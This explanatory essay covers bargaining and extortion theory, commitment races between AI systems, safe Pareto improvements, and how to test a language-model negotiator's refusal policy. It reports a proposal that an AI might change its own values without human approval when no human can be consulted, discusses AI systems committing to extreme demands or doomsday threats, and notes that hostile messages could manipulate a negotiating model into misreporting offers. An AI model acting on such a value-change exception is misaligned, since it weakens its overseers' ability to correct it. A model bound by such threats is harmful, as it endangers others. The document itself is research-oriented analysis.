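The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to build this kind of expectation into the definition of a threat. He held that a threat leaves someone worse off than in the "expected" course of events, meaning both what would probably happen and what morality requires. This definition works well for the drowning child, but it depends on people agreeing beforehand about what morality requires, and often they don't. For example, when firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

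### Fair shares and customs

We can easily tell a fair demand from extortion by asking whether the responder wants more than her fair share, but the definition then depends on a theory of fairness. A responder with square-root utility who demands $5 is asking for exactly her fair share under equal division, but for 50% more than she would get under the Nash solution. A proposer who considers the Nash solution fair could honestly see her as an extortionist.

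This test also leaves out how she enforces the demand. If she threatens to burn down the proposer's house unless he offers $5, she is extorting him even though she asks only for her fair share. The test works better combined with the default test, so that a refusal is acceptable if the responder demands no more than her fair share and threatens only to walk away from the deal.

The last test is whether the wider culture regards the threatened act as legitimate. "I'll call the police if you break into my house" threatens harm, but few people object to it, because this is how we normally deal with burglars and most of us are better off for it. People can also rely on custom to decide what share is fair when theories disagree, but a custom can itself be unfair. If everyone were used to responders accepting $2 of a $10 pot, a responder who held out for $5 would seem greedy, although she wants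 only half.

Whether a threatened act is legal doesn't settle whether the threat is extortion. Elhauge describes a couple who agreed to buy a house and then divorced. They threatened to go through with the purchase and resell the house to an undesirable buyer, which would have lost them even more money than just completing the deal. They had the right to resell the house, but the court refused to enforce the contract change they had obtained by threatening to do so.

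People do seem to resist greedier demands more. In the basic version of Dufwenberg and colleagues' game, sharing gave the second player between $11 and $15 out of $20. When second players could send messages, first players shared 85% of the time if this meant giving up $11, but only 25% of the time if it meant giving up $15. Fairness is one explanation, but punishing a first player who didn't share also cost the second player $5 when the demand was $15, compared with $1 when it was $11, so first players may have thought punishment less likely at the higher demand.

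### How the proposer can reply to an excessive demand

The proposer doesn't need a perfect definition of extortion. He needs a way of replying that makes excessive demands unprofitable. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Ultimatum game* suggests one that mirrors the acceptance curve. If the responder will accept nothing less than *D* dollars, and the proposer thinks that her fair share is $5, he should offer *D* with a probability *p* such that

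*p* × *D* ≤ 5, which rearranges to *p* ≤ 5 / *D*.

If she demands $9, he offers it at most about 55% of the time, so she averages no more than about $5. If she demands $6, he offers it slightly less than five times in six. He averages about 55 cents against the first demand and $3.33 against the second. Always giving in would get him more, $1 and $4 respectively, but never giving in would get him nothing if she rejects anything below her demand.

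The rule replaces "never give in to threats" with "never let a threat pay". The proposer can always agree to a demand for $5, because it gets the responder only what he thinks she should have. The two maxims then no longer conflict. He applies the same rule to the $5 and $9 demands, and responds to them differently because of his idea of a fair share.

The rest of the time, he has to offer little enough that the responder can't gain by bluffing. Suppose he offers $9 with 55% probability and $5 otherwise. If she was bluffing and would accept $5, she averages $7.20, so she gains by bluffing. Yudkowsky suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. She then averages $4.50 if she refuses the $1, and $5 if she takes it.

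He also suggests offering $5 every time, which never rewards an excessive demand. This is the better choice if there is more than an 11% chance that the responder is bluffing and would accept $5, because the proposer then averages more than the 55 cents he could otherwise expect.

All this assumes he knows what the demand is worth to the other side. That is easy to work out when the demand is for money, and harder when it is, say, that he fire an employee. If he has no idea what the other side would gain, he can't calculate a safe rate of compliance, and the simplest policy is to refuse.

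### A rock with "$9" written on it

Suppose the responder is a machine that accepts $9 or more and rejects everything else. A causal proposer gives in and keeps $1, as he does with the updateless responder who holds out for $9. He would also leave $9 beside a rock with "$9" painted on it if the rules let him keep his share only by doing so, which seems odd because a rock can't bargain.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on where the machine came from. If someone designed it, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. If he gave in to machines like this, any responder who could rewrite her own decision procedure would turn herself into one. But if the machine is a natural feature of the environment, he should take what he can get, just as a driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, since refusing to swerve wouldn't make boulders fall less often.

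The right response to a machine's unfair offer depends on whether someone made the machine, or put it there, because of how people would respond to it. The same applies to a customer service clerk who truthfully says that he has no authority to give refunds. If the company took that authority away so that customers would give up, the customer should respond as though the company itself had refused. A buyer whose employer has set a maximum price raises the same question, because the limit may reflect what the employer can afford or may be there to make sellers lower their prices.

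Extortionists benefit from making their demands look like natural obstacles, so the proposer will often be unsure which he faces. Suppose he can't tell natural machines from designed ones. Following the 55% rule costs him 45 cents on average for every natural machine he meets. Always offering $9 costs him $4 each time it leads someone who would have accepted $5 to send a machine instead. Always offering $9 is therefore better only if this happens less than about once for every nine natural machines. Demands for $9 rarely arise naturally in negotiations between people, so the 55% rule is usually better there. Obstacles like boulders usually are natural, so giving in to them is usually better.

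### Does anything favor the fair side?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects that the target of an unfair demand and the person who makes it are in the same position. The target says they will usually resist, and the threatener says they will demand $9, whatever the other does. Each hopes the other will adapt, and nothing in the form of the two strategies favors the fair one.

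DiGiovanni uses "Fair Policy" to mean committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it solves the bargaining problem only if almost everyone follows it, or if the other side takes it as given and makes the best reply. The second assumption is hard to justify. Someone who follows the Fair Policy refuses to make the best reply to a demand for $9 because that would make her exploitable, and the other side may reason the same way about her demand.

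A responder who demands $9 from proposers following the 55% rule averages $4.95, only five cents less than she would get by demanding $5. If just over 1% of proposers are pushovers who always give in, demanding $9 earns her more on average than demanding $5. If the other proposers comply only half the time, more than 11% must be pushovers, and if the others never comply, more than 55% must be. A responder who expects to meet many pushovers may therefore demand $9 even if she knows exactly how the other proposers will behave.

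DiGiovanni doubts the reply that sufficiently intelligent agents will all work out that the Fair Policy is best. They may have to bargain over something important before they are intelligent enough to work this out. Even if they share a decision theory, they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. And there may be no single best method to converge on, since what works depends on whom one bargains with. Agents who have dealt mostly with pushovers will learn different lessons than those who have dealt mostly with stubborn people.

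Yudkowsky points out that once people agree on fair shares, nobody can gain by claiming more or less than others think they deserve. This explains why the standard would last, but not why it would be fair. If everyone believed that responders deserved $9, the same rules would discourage proposers from offering less.

A better reply is that fair demands are compatible with each other. Two people who each insist on half can make a deal, but they get nothing if both insist on $9. DiGiovanni accepts this. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, and he notes that evolution tends to favor symmetric ideas of fairness. But he argues that this doesn't guarantee fair demands, particularly from AI systems whose values differ from ours and which might consider the possible gains worth the risk of conflict.

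He seems right that logic alone doesn't rule out extortion. Someone bargaining with other people can also consider that they usually know the idea of an even split and may well expect one. A responder facing a stranger with unknown values has less reason to think that a demand for $5 will succeed where one for $9 would fail.

### Refusing without spite

A responder who follows the acceptance curve refuses low offers just often enough that the proposer doesn't earn more from them than from fair ones. She doesn't mind the proposer having money, and would accept every offer if that didn't encourage him to offer less.

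A spiteful responder wants the proposer to have less, whether or not this changes what anyone offers. Dufwenberg and colleagues' model of anger works in this way. When a player is frustrated, her utility is

her money − *θ* × *F* × the other player's money,

where *F* is her frustration in dollars and *θ* measures how strongly it makes her want to hurt the other player. If she expected $13 and he grabs $17, leaving her $3, her frustration is 10, so accepting gives her a utility of 3 − 170*θ*, and punishing gives her zero. She punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, which means that taking a dollar away from him is worth more than about 18 cents to her.

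In this model, a responder at a given level of frustration is more willing to punish the proposer the more he stands to lose. She also has no reason to refuse only as often as it takes to make a greedy offer unprofitable. If she is angry enough, she refuses $1 out of $10 every time, whereas under the acceptance curve she would accept it about 55% of the time.

The two motives are easier to tell apart if the rules allow a milder response. Suppose the responder can accept $4 and also throw away any part of the proposer's $6. A responder who only wants to make low offers unprofitable would accept and throw away slightly more than $1, leaving the proposer with a little less than the $5 he would get from an even split. She would keep her own $4. A spiteful responder would throw away all $6.

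## What to do when both sides have committed

If committing to a demand gets a bargainer a better deal, both sides have a reason to do it, and their demands may add up to more than there is to divide. Suppose a buyer and a seller have a $10 gain to divide, and each chooses how to bargain without knowing the other's choice. A hard bargainer makes a binding demand for $8. A soft one asks for $5 but settles for $2 if the other side is hard. The table lists the seller's share first.

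| | Soft buyer | Hard buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft seller** | $5, $5 | $2, $8 |
| **Hard seller** | $8, $2 | $0, $0 |

Two hard bargainers both get nothing, because they have committed to incompatible demands, which add up to $16. The game has the same structure as chicken, where being soft corresponds to swerving. It is an equilibrium for either the buyer or the seller to be hard while the other is soft, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which it is hard.

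There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses randomly between hard and soft. If the other side is hard with probability *p*, a hard bargainer averages 8(1 − *p*) and a soft one averages 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 60%. In 36% of meetings, both sides are then hard and get nothing. Each side averages $3.20, although two soft bargainers would get $5 each.

Deals can fail much more often if the two sides misjudge each other. A side does better by being hard if it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to be hard. If both sides think that probability is 50%, both will be hard and they will never make a deal.

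### Commitments that might not hold

In real negotiations, people can often take a commitment back if they accept some loss. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modeled this in two stages. Each side first makes a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and both decide at the same time whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's terms. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that the talks can fail, and that if large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure.

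A simplified version of the model suggests why even weak commitments can do harm. Suppose a side that demands $8 has some chance of being stuck, because backing down would cost it more than $5. Otherwise it can back down for free. If both back down, they split the money evenly. A bargainer who isn't stuck faces the same choice as before. Sticking to the demand brings $8 if the other side backs down and nothing if it doesn't, while backing down brings $5 or $2 in those same cases. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each therefore still sticks to its demand 60% of the time. If only 10% of bargainers are stuck, enough of the others bluff to bring the total to 60%, and both sides still get nothing in 36% of these disputes.

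In this equilibrium, demanding $8 is the better choice whatever the other side does. Against an opponent who demands $8, a bargainer can expect $3.20 by making the same demand and $2 by being soft. Against a soft opponent, a bargainer gets $8 by demanding it and $5 by being soft. A bargainer who expects the other side to demand $8 does better to be soft only if the chance of being stuck with a commitment is above about 77%.

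Weak commitments can be less harmful under other rules. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies bargainers who try to commit before the talks start but may still be able to compromise. As both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, every equilibrium approaches a general version of the Nash solution.

### Pretending to be stubborn

In a strike, both sides may hold out for weeks, although both lose money while they wait. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) attribute such delays to a small chance that either side is stubborn. A stubborn bargainer always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. Other bargainers can pretend to be stubborn. A bargainer who reveals that she was pretending soon ends up accepting the other side's demand, so each side keeps pretending and waits for the other to give in.

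Suppose the buyer and the seller both demand $8, and each week of delay costs them 10% of whatever they eventually get. If the seller gives in now, she gets $2, so waiting another week costs her 20 cents. If the buyer gives in, she gets $6 more than that. Waiting is worthwhile only if he has at least a 3.3% chance of giving in that week. In equilibrium he gives in at exactly this rate, and so does she. In general, side *i* gives in at the rate

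*λ*ᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *α*ᵢ) / (*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1),

where *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the shares the two sides demand and *r*ⱼ is the rate at which side *j* loses value by waiting.

Two bargainers who are both pretending therefore take about 15 weeks on average to reach a deal. Each can expect to get $2, the same as from giving in at the start, and the delay destroys the other $6. If both demanded $6 instead, a deal would take about two and a half weeks and each could expect to get $4.

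In this model, a bargainer with a stronger reputation for stubbornness gets much more. Suppose both sides demand $8, and 10% of buyers are stubborn but only 1% of sellers are. The seller then gives in immediately 90% of the time, and a buyer who is only pretending to be stubborn gets $7.40 on average.

Modest demands also help the side that makes them. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the seller demands $6 and the buyer demands $8. The buyer loses more by waiting, because he would get $4 by giving in and she would get only $2. He gives in immediately 90% of the time, so she expects $5.60 and he expects $4.

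Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears if each side can imitate many kinds of stubborn bargainer and truly stubborn bargainers are extremely rare. The shares are then inversely proportional to impatience, so two equally patient sides get $5 each, while a side twice as impatient as the other gets a third of the money. This is encouraging for a responder who insists on half. But they assume that both sides know how common each kind of stubbornness is, and bargainers who disagree about that might hold out much longer.

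Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model by introducing stubborn types into a laboratory bargaining game. Participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents who choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. If one commits to demanding $8 and the other finds out, the other accepts the remaining $2. Both therefore want to commit as early as possible.

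An agent can commit early, whatever the clock time, by committing before it has thought about what the other side will demand. The demand then can't influence its commitment, whereas an agent that has worked out the demand may feel forced to adapt to it. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they end up at war. The disagreement could be tiny. For the responder with square-root utility, the Nash solution gives $3.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $3.82, so a proposer committed to the first and a responder committed to the second would lose the whole $10 because of a 49-cent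 difference.

People usually can't bind themselves this firmly. When a friend of Kokotajlo's was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make the threat irrevocable. A program that can rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself that way. Even so, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

Parfit described a similar disaster in *Reasons and Persons*. A man on a desert island has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to force the only other inhabitant to work for him. The other man frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the first man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores him, and the bomb kills them both.

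Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only foolish agents get into commitment races, because a sensible agent doesn't care who committed first. His rule is to respond to excessive demands at random, so someone who thinks half is fair accepts a demand for $8 of $10 slightly less than five times in eight. The person making the demand then averages just under $5, however early they committed. The person following the rule averages about $1.25, compared with $2 for always giving in, so the rule loses money against people who have already committed.

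Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this way. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't derive his answer from first principles.

### When the other side doesn't adapt

DiGiovanni's objection to the "Fair Policy" applies here too, because the policy works only if the other side shares it or adapts to it. A buyer who committed to $8 before he knew the seller's policy does neither. It is too late for her policy to deter him, and about 38% of the time it leaves them both with nothing.

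The buyer wasn't necessarily foolish to commit. As DiGiovanni explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a choice can be the best available given what someone knew and still turn out badly. In the $10 game, a buyer who thinks that 70% of sellers are soft and the rest are hard expects $5.60 from being hard and $4.10 from being soft. If he then meets a hard seller, almost any deal would have been better for both of them, but he couldn't have known that the seller would be hard.

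Updateless agents face this problem too. Updatelessness may keep an agent from making a careless commitment, such as one that overlooks another reasonable idea of fairness. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are still in a game of chicken. Each has reason to hold firm if it initially expected the other to give in, and nothing guarantees that their initial beliefs are compatible.

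DiGiovanni also doubts that Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, in which each side lists concessions that are progressively worse for both, would solve the problem. Suppose one AI, Clippy, is confident that another, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear an all-out fight and may demand more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need proof of what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is hard to provide.

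DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but he thinks people are too confident in their explanations of why.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can take its time over a commitment as long as it doesn't find out what the other side has chosen. If both sides do this, neither can intimidate the other with an extreme demand, so both have reason to claim about half.

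The post also gives a rule for claims that overlap slightly. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x*%, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

so each gets 47%, and the disagreement costs them 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

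The further penalty discourages greedy claims. Without it, someone could claim 70%, hoping the other side would accept 30%, and still keep 49% against anyone who claimed 51%. If both sides apply the full rule, the greedy side gets only 28%, but the other gets only 9%. The rule therefore works much better for small disagreements than for large ones.

A day after publishing the post, its author put the chance that the solution works at 75%. He worried that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later he reported a flaw that he thought might be fatal. An agent seems to do better by making an exception and giving in to anyone who made an extreme demand before learning of the exception. The exception can't have encouraged those people, so it appears to have no downside. But if many agents reason this way, people who commit blindly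 to extreme demands will do well again, and the race may return. The author still thinks the rule could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Making a commitment conditional

The seller could also commit to demanding $8 unless the buyer has made an incompatible commitment, in which case she backs down. She would still get $8 from a soft buyer and $2 from a hard one. If the buyer had made the same conditional commitment, both would back down and get $5.

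A seller who makes this conditional commitment never does worse than if she were soft. But an unconditionally hard buyer still gets $8 from her, as he would from a soft seller, so he has the same reason to be hard. If both sides replaced being soft with this commitment, they would still be playing chicken, and in the mixed equilibrium both sides would still get nothing in 36% of meetings.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a similar reason why two AI systems might both lock in demands for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could commit to back down if the demands clash, but might fear that the other would take advantage of this. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.)

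Conditional commitments are more useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can use a program that cooperates only if the other player's program does. Both players already want mutual cooperation. The buyer and the seller want different divisions, so they also have to agree on what to make their commitments conditional on.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Bargainers whose commitments conflict can sometimes undo them. If each signed a contract to pay a friend a penalty for accepting less than $8, the friends may release both sides for a small fee. Schelling saw this as a weakness of such contracts, but it could make a deal possible when both sides have committed. The releases have to take effect at the same time, or the side released first will have to settle for $2.

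The two sides can also arrange a fallback in advance. DiGiovanni describes "renegotiation programs", which leave each side's demand alone and change only what happens when the demands clash. Suppose the seller demands $5 and the buyer demands $8:

1. Each side checks whether the other has also committed to renegotiate. If not, it makes its usual demand and offers no fallback.
2. If both have committed to renegotiate, they still demand $5 and $8.
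3. When the demands clash, each side proposes one or more outcomes that are better for both than no deal.
4. If their proposals match, they accept that outcome. Otherwise they get nothing, as before.

The fallback shouldn't reward anyone for holding out. The seller can limit her proposals to outcomes that give the buyer at most $5, which he could have had by accepting her terms. The buyer can likewise limit her to the $2 she could have had by accepting his. The best outcome within both limits gives her $2 and him $5. Together they lose $3 instead of $10, and neither is worse off than if they had given in completely. DiGiovanni says he and his colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent would choose to take part in an arrangement like this.

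In this example, the fallback is the same as under Armstrong's variant of Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, where each side receives what the other considers a fair share for it. It also has the same weakness, since a buyer who demanded $9 instead of $8 would still get $5 after a clash, while the seller would get only $1.

In DiGiovanni's own example, which has higher stakes, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize control after the talks failed, but neither would use the device.

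### Safe Pareto improvements

Renegotiation can be a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term and the first formal model of the idea. An agreement to split the $10 evenly would raise each side's average from $3.20 to $5, but it doesn't qualify because a hard bargainer who would have met a soft one loses $3.

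In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, each side bargains through a delegate and doesn't know how the delegates will play. The two sides have the delegates play a different game, which is meant to be strategically equivalent to the original but have better results for everyone (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Fellows' Spotlight*).

Suppose the buyer and the seller agree that if their delegates clash, meaning both are hard, each side will get $1 and the other $8 will go to waste. They still pay the delegates as if a clash brought nothing, so the delegates have no reason to change how they play. In the mixed equilibrium they still clash 36% of the time, and the extra $1 from each clash raises each side's average from $3.20 to $3.56. However often the delegates clashed, the agreement would not leave either side worse off.

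The agreement can backfire if the people choosing between hard and soft know that a clash has become less costly. The table compares what happens when they behave as before with the new mixed equilibrium when they adjust. (With a $2 fallback, being hard is never worse than being soft, so both sides are always hard.)

| Each side gets from a clash | Behavior | Hard | Meetings that clash | Each side's average |
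|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Original | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $1 | Unchanged | 60% | 36% | $3.56 |
| $1 | Adjusted | 75% | 56% | $2.75 |
| $2 | Unchanged | 60% | 36% | $3.92 |
| $2 | Adjusted | 100% | 100% | $2.00 |

Softening the conflict makes both sides poorer if they respond by bargaining harder. A seller who wants to use a fallback needs to show that she won't bargain harder, for instance by letting the buyer see how she pays her delegate.

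Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check afterward. The players might promise not to use certain actions, or they might play a "token game", in which they promise what they will do after each combination of announcements and then make the announcements, which mean nothing in themselves. Finding out whether such an improvement exists can be computationally hard.

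A related idea, the surrogate goal, is meant to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Suppose a shop owner tells her delegate to concede as much to protect a worthless vase as to protect her windows. If the vase is slightly easier to break, an extortionist will threaten it instead of the windows. He gets the same concessions either way, but if the delegate refuses, the owner loses only the vase. The delegate has to take both threats equally seriously, or the extortionist will threaten the windows.

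### What could stop agents from adopting these remedies

Even if an arrangement would help everyone who joins, each side may have reasons not to join. DiGiovanni's agenda describes three risks. The other side might join and then demand more, it might stay out and bargain harder against those who join, or the two sides might insist on different arrangements.

The seller could reassure the buyer about the first risk by making the same demand whether or not he joins. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. The buyer then doesn't weaken his bargaining position by joining. But the seller could meet this condition and still have raised her demand in advance because she expected him to join. For example, she might demand 60% from everyone, although she would have demanded 50% if she had known he would stay out.

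A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out by requiring her to demand what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't join. It also protects people who never join from higher demands. DiGiovanni finds the argument for it less clear than the one for participation independence, although some researchers consider it important.

Both conditions concern what someone would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to verify. A surrogate goal may avoid this problem if the other side can check that the delegate has the goal and makes all the decisions.

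A buyer who stays out might also demand more from a seller because she has offered a fallback. He seems to have little reason to try this if she withholds the fallback from anyone who does, but he might not look at the details of her policy. If he has a fixed habit of demanding more from anyone who uses such arrangements, withholding the fallback won't change his demand.

Disagreement over which arrangement to use looks more manageable. Each side can propose a range of fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving in, as in the renegotiation example, and the two ranges then share an outcome. But the proof in the 2024 paper assumes that both sides commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, though he wants to check it further.

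DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. He worries mainly that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, will accidentally rule these improvements out, for instance by making crude commitments too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing current models for this, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal later will no longer suffer if the threats are carried out, so it has less reason to keep those demands moderate.

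Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt the goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

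## Setting and testing the refusal policy of an automated negotiator

A program that bargains for someone decides which offers to refuse, but its user bears the cost. If it turns down $4 out of $10, the user goes without the $4. The user may not know how often to expect this, especially if the program is a language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Nobody sets in advance how often a language model will accept offers of each size (its acceptance curve), so the designer has to measure it.

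### How language models respond to low offers

Some models accept almost any offer. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), Google's Gemma-7B, a small model, played the ultimatum game 100 times in each setting, with pots of 2 to 10 units. The lowest offer it accepted more than half the time was close to one unit, the smallest positive offer possible. When the prompt gave the player a name and a gender, this threshold was about one and a half units, with little difference between men and women.

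Corazzini and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the model's choices. They estimated its *α*, the weight placed on getting less than the other player, at about 0.45, and give 0.6 to 1.0 as typical of people. The estimate fits the model's behavior badly, because a responder with that *α* would refuse anything under about $2.40 out of $10, while one who accepts $1 must have an *α* of 1/8 or less. The acceptance rate for each offer is more useful to a designer than a fitted parameter.

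Telling a model what kind of bargainer to be affects its behavior, but less than one might expect. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 games with $10 at stake, using six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, two versions of Llama and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair players always reached a deal. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder reached one 95% of the time, and two greedy players 94% of the time.

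These figures are weak evidence of how often the models would refuse a final offer, because a refusal only started another round, up to a limit of five. The results for the greedy proposers are more useful. These proposers chose a strategy labeled greedy in 896 of 899 opening offers, yet on average they ended up with only 60–64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, and they suspect that training models to be cooperative weakens the effect of such instructions. A designer who writes "be fair" or "be tough" in a prompt therefore still doesn't know which offers the agent will refuse.

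Inducing an emotion in a model can also change how often it refuses. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 with pots of $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half. The prompt stated the split and the rule about refusals, and asked for a one-word answer. The researchers induced an emotion either by describing it in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Sadness and disgust made most of the models refuse more often, as they do with people. The main exception was a version of Olmo3 that answers without reasoning first.

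Their measure was a single refusal rate across all the unfair offers, so it doesn't show which offers accounted for the extra refusals. Refusing $1 offers more often costs the user money and deters nobody if offering $1 was already a bad choice for the proposer, whereas refusing $4 offers more often might persuade the proposer to offer $5.

The emotional effects matter because the other side writes part of what a negotiating model reads, so a proposer could try to word his messages to make the model accept more offers. Tak and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation in general, and another of their results suggests it could be strong. When the prompt described even mild fear, a Qwen3 model almost entirely stopped choosing gambles over sure sums of money.

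A model's refusals may also shift when a developer adjusts it for another purpose. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B when prompted to be generous or selfish in the dictator game. They then pushed its activity toward the generous pattern while it played other games. In the ultimatum game, this raised both its offers and the minimum it would accept, and pushing the other way lowered both. A developer who makes a model kinder may therefore also make it reject more deals on its users' behalf, and should measure the acceptance curve again after any such change.

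### What these experiments can show

None of these four studies tested the leading models of 2026 or had a model bargain for a real user, so their figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how a current agent would behave.

A model is also likely to recognize the ultimatum game, because many books and papers describe it. Tak and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may be why sadness and disgust had such consistent effects. A model that has learned how people play may reproduce their choices when a prompt mentions a proposer and $10, but behave quite differently when selling a car. A designer can check for this by disguising the game, for instance as a last bid of $4,370 for a used printing press. If the disguised version produces a different acceptance curve, that curve is probably the better guide to how the model will negotiate.

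Testing without real money matters less with a model than with people, because a model loses nothing either way. The text it reads in the test needs to resemble the text it will read at work, including the amounts of money. The designer should therefore offer the same percentages of $10 and of $10,000 to see whether the model refuses less often when the stakes are high, as people do.

Some models also seem to misjudge what a deal is worth to their own side. Tak and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model for the lowest price at which it would sell various small objects and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it would sell for $5.17 but pay $7.89. People, by contrast, usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. An agent that valued its user's property this way could sell it for less than it is worth to the user, so the user should state the minimum price.

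### Finding the proposer's best offer

A basic test checks whether a proposer who knows the agent's policy could gain by offering less than the fair share:

1. Fix the pot and the fair share, and use the same instructions and settings that the agent will have in real negotiations.
2. Make offers across the whole range, many times each and in several wordings, and record how often the agent accepts each one.
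3. Multiply each acceptance rate by the amount the proposer would keep.
4. Check that the result is highest when he offers the fair share.

This invented example shows acceptance rates from a test with a $10 pot and a fair share of $5. The fourth column gives the limit from the formula for the acceptance curve.

| Offer | Agent accepts | Proposer's average | Limit on acceptance | User's average |
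|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 95% | $5.70 | 83.3% | $3.80 |
| $3 | 70% | $4.90 | 71.4% | $2.10 |
| $2 | 40% | $3.20 | 62.5% | $0.80 |

The proposer does best by offering $4, which makes the policy exploitable. Offers of $3 and $2 don't have this problem, and the agent refuses $2 more often than it needs to. To fix the policy, the designer has to lower the acceptance rate for $4 to just under 83%.

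The fix lowers the user's average payoff from $3.80 to about $3.33 when a proposer would offer $4 regardless, but a proposer who knows the policy will offer $5 instead. If everyone would have offered $4 under the old policy, the new one earns the user more on average when more than 28% of proposers know about it and respond by offering $5.

The test needs enough runs to tell a safe acceptance rate from an unsafe one. If the agent accepts $4 in 19 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 75% to nearly 100%, so the policy might still be safe. If it accepts in 95 of 100 runs, the interval is about 89% to 98%, and the policy clearly fails. Rates close to the limit take many more runs to check. Showing that an acceptance rate of 70% for $3 is below the limit of 71.4% would take around 4,000 runs. Lowering the rate to 65% would reduce this to about 200 runs, but would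 cost the user an average of 15 cents per $3 offer.

Testing only whole-dollar offers can also miss an agent that always accepts $4.50 as close enough to half, which lets the proposer keep $5.50. The sweep should include offers just under half. It should also include generous offers, since an agent instructed to be selfless might reject more than half.

The designer should also check that the agent's decision depends on the offer. In one of Tak and colleagues' other tasks, the Olmo3 version that doesn't reason first mostly chose according to the order in which the prompt listed the options. Changing the order of "accept" and "reject" would reveal this problem.

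Counting the offers an agent accepts is a more reliable way to check whether it is following its policy than having another model judge its explanations. Yadav and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of such explanations with those of three human annotators and found a weak correlation of 0.28. The correlation was almost zero on whether a responder's reasoning matched its assigned belief, though the humans often disagreed about this too.

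Much of this work becomes unnecessary if the language model doesn't make the final choice. It could read the other side's message and pass the offer to a few lines of ordinary code, which look up the acceptance probability and draw a random number to decide whether to accept. The designer then knows the acceptance curve exactly. The remaining risk is that the model misreads an offer, or that a cleverly worded message causes it to report a $2 offer as $5.

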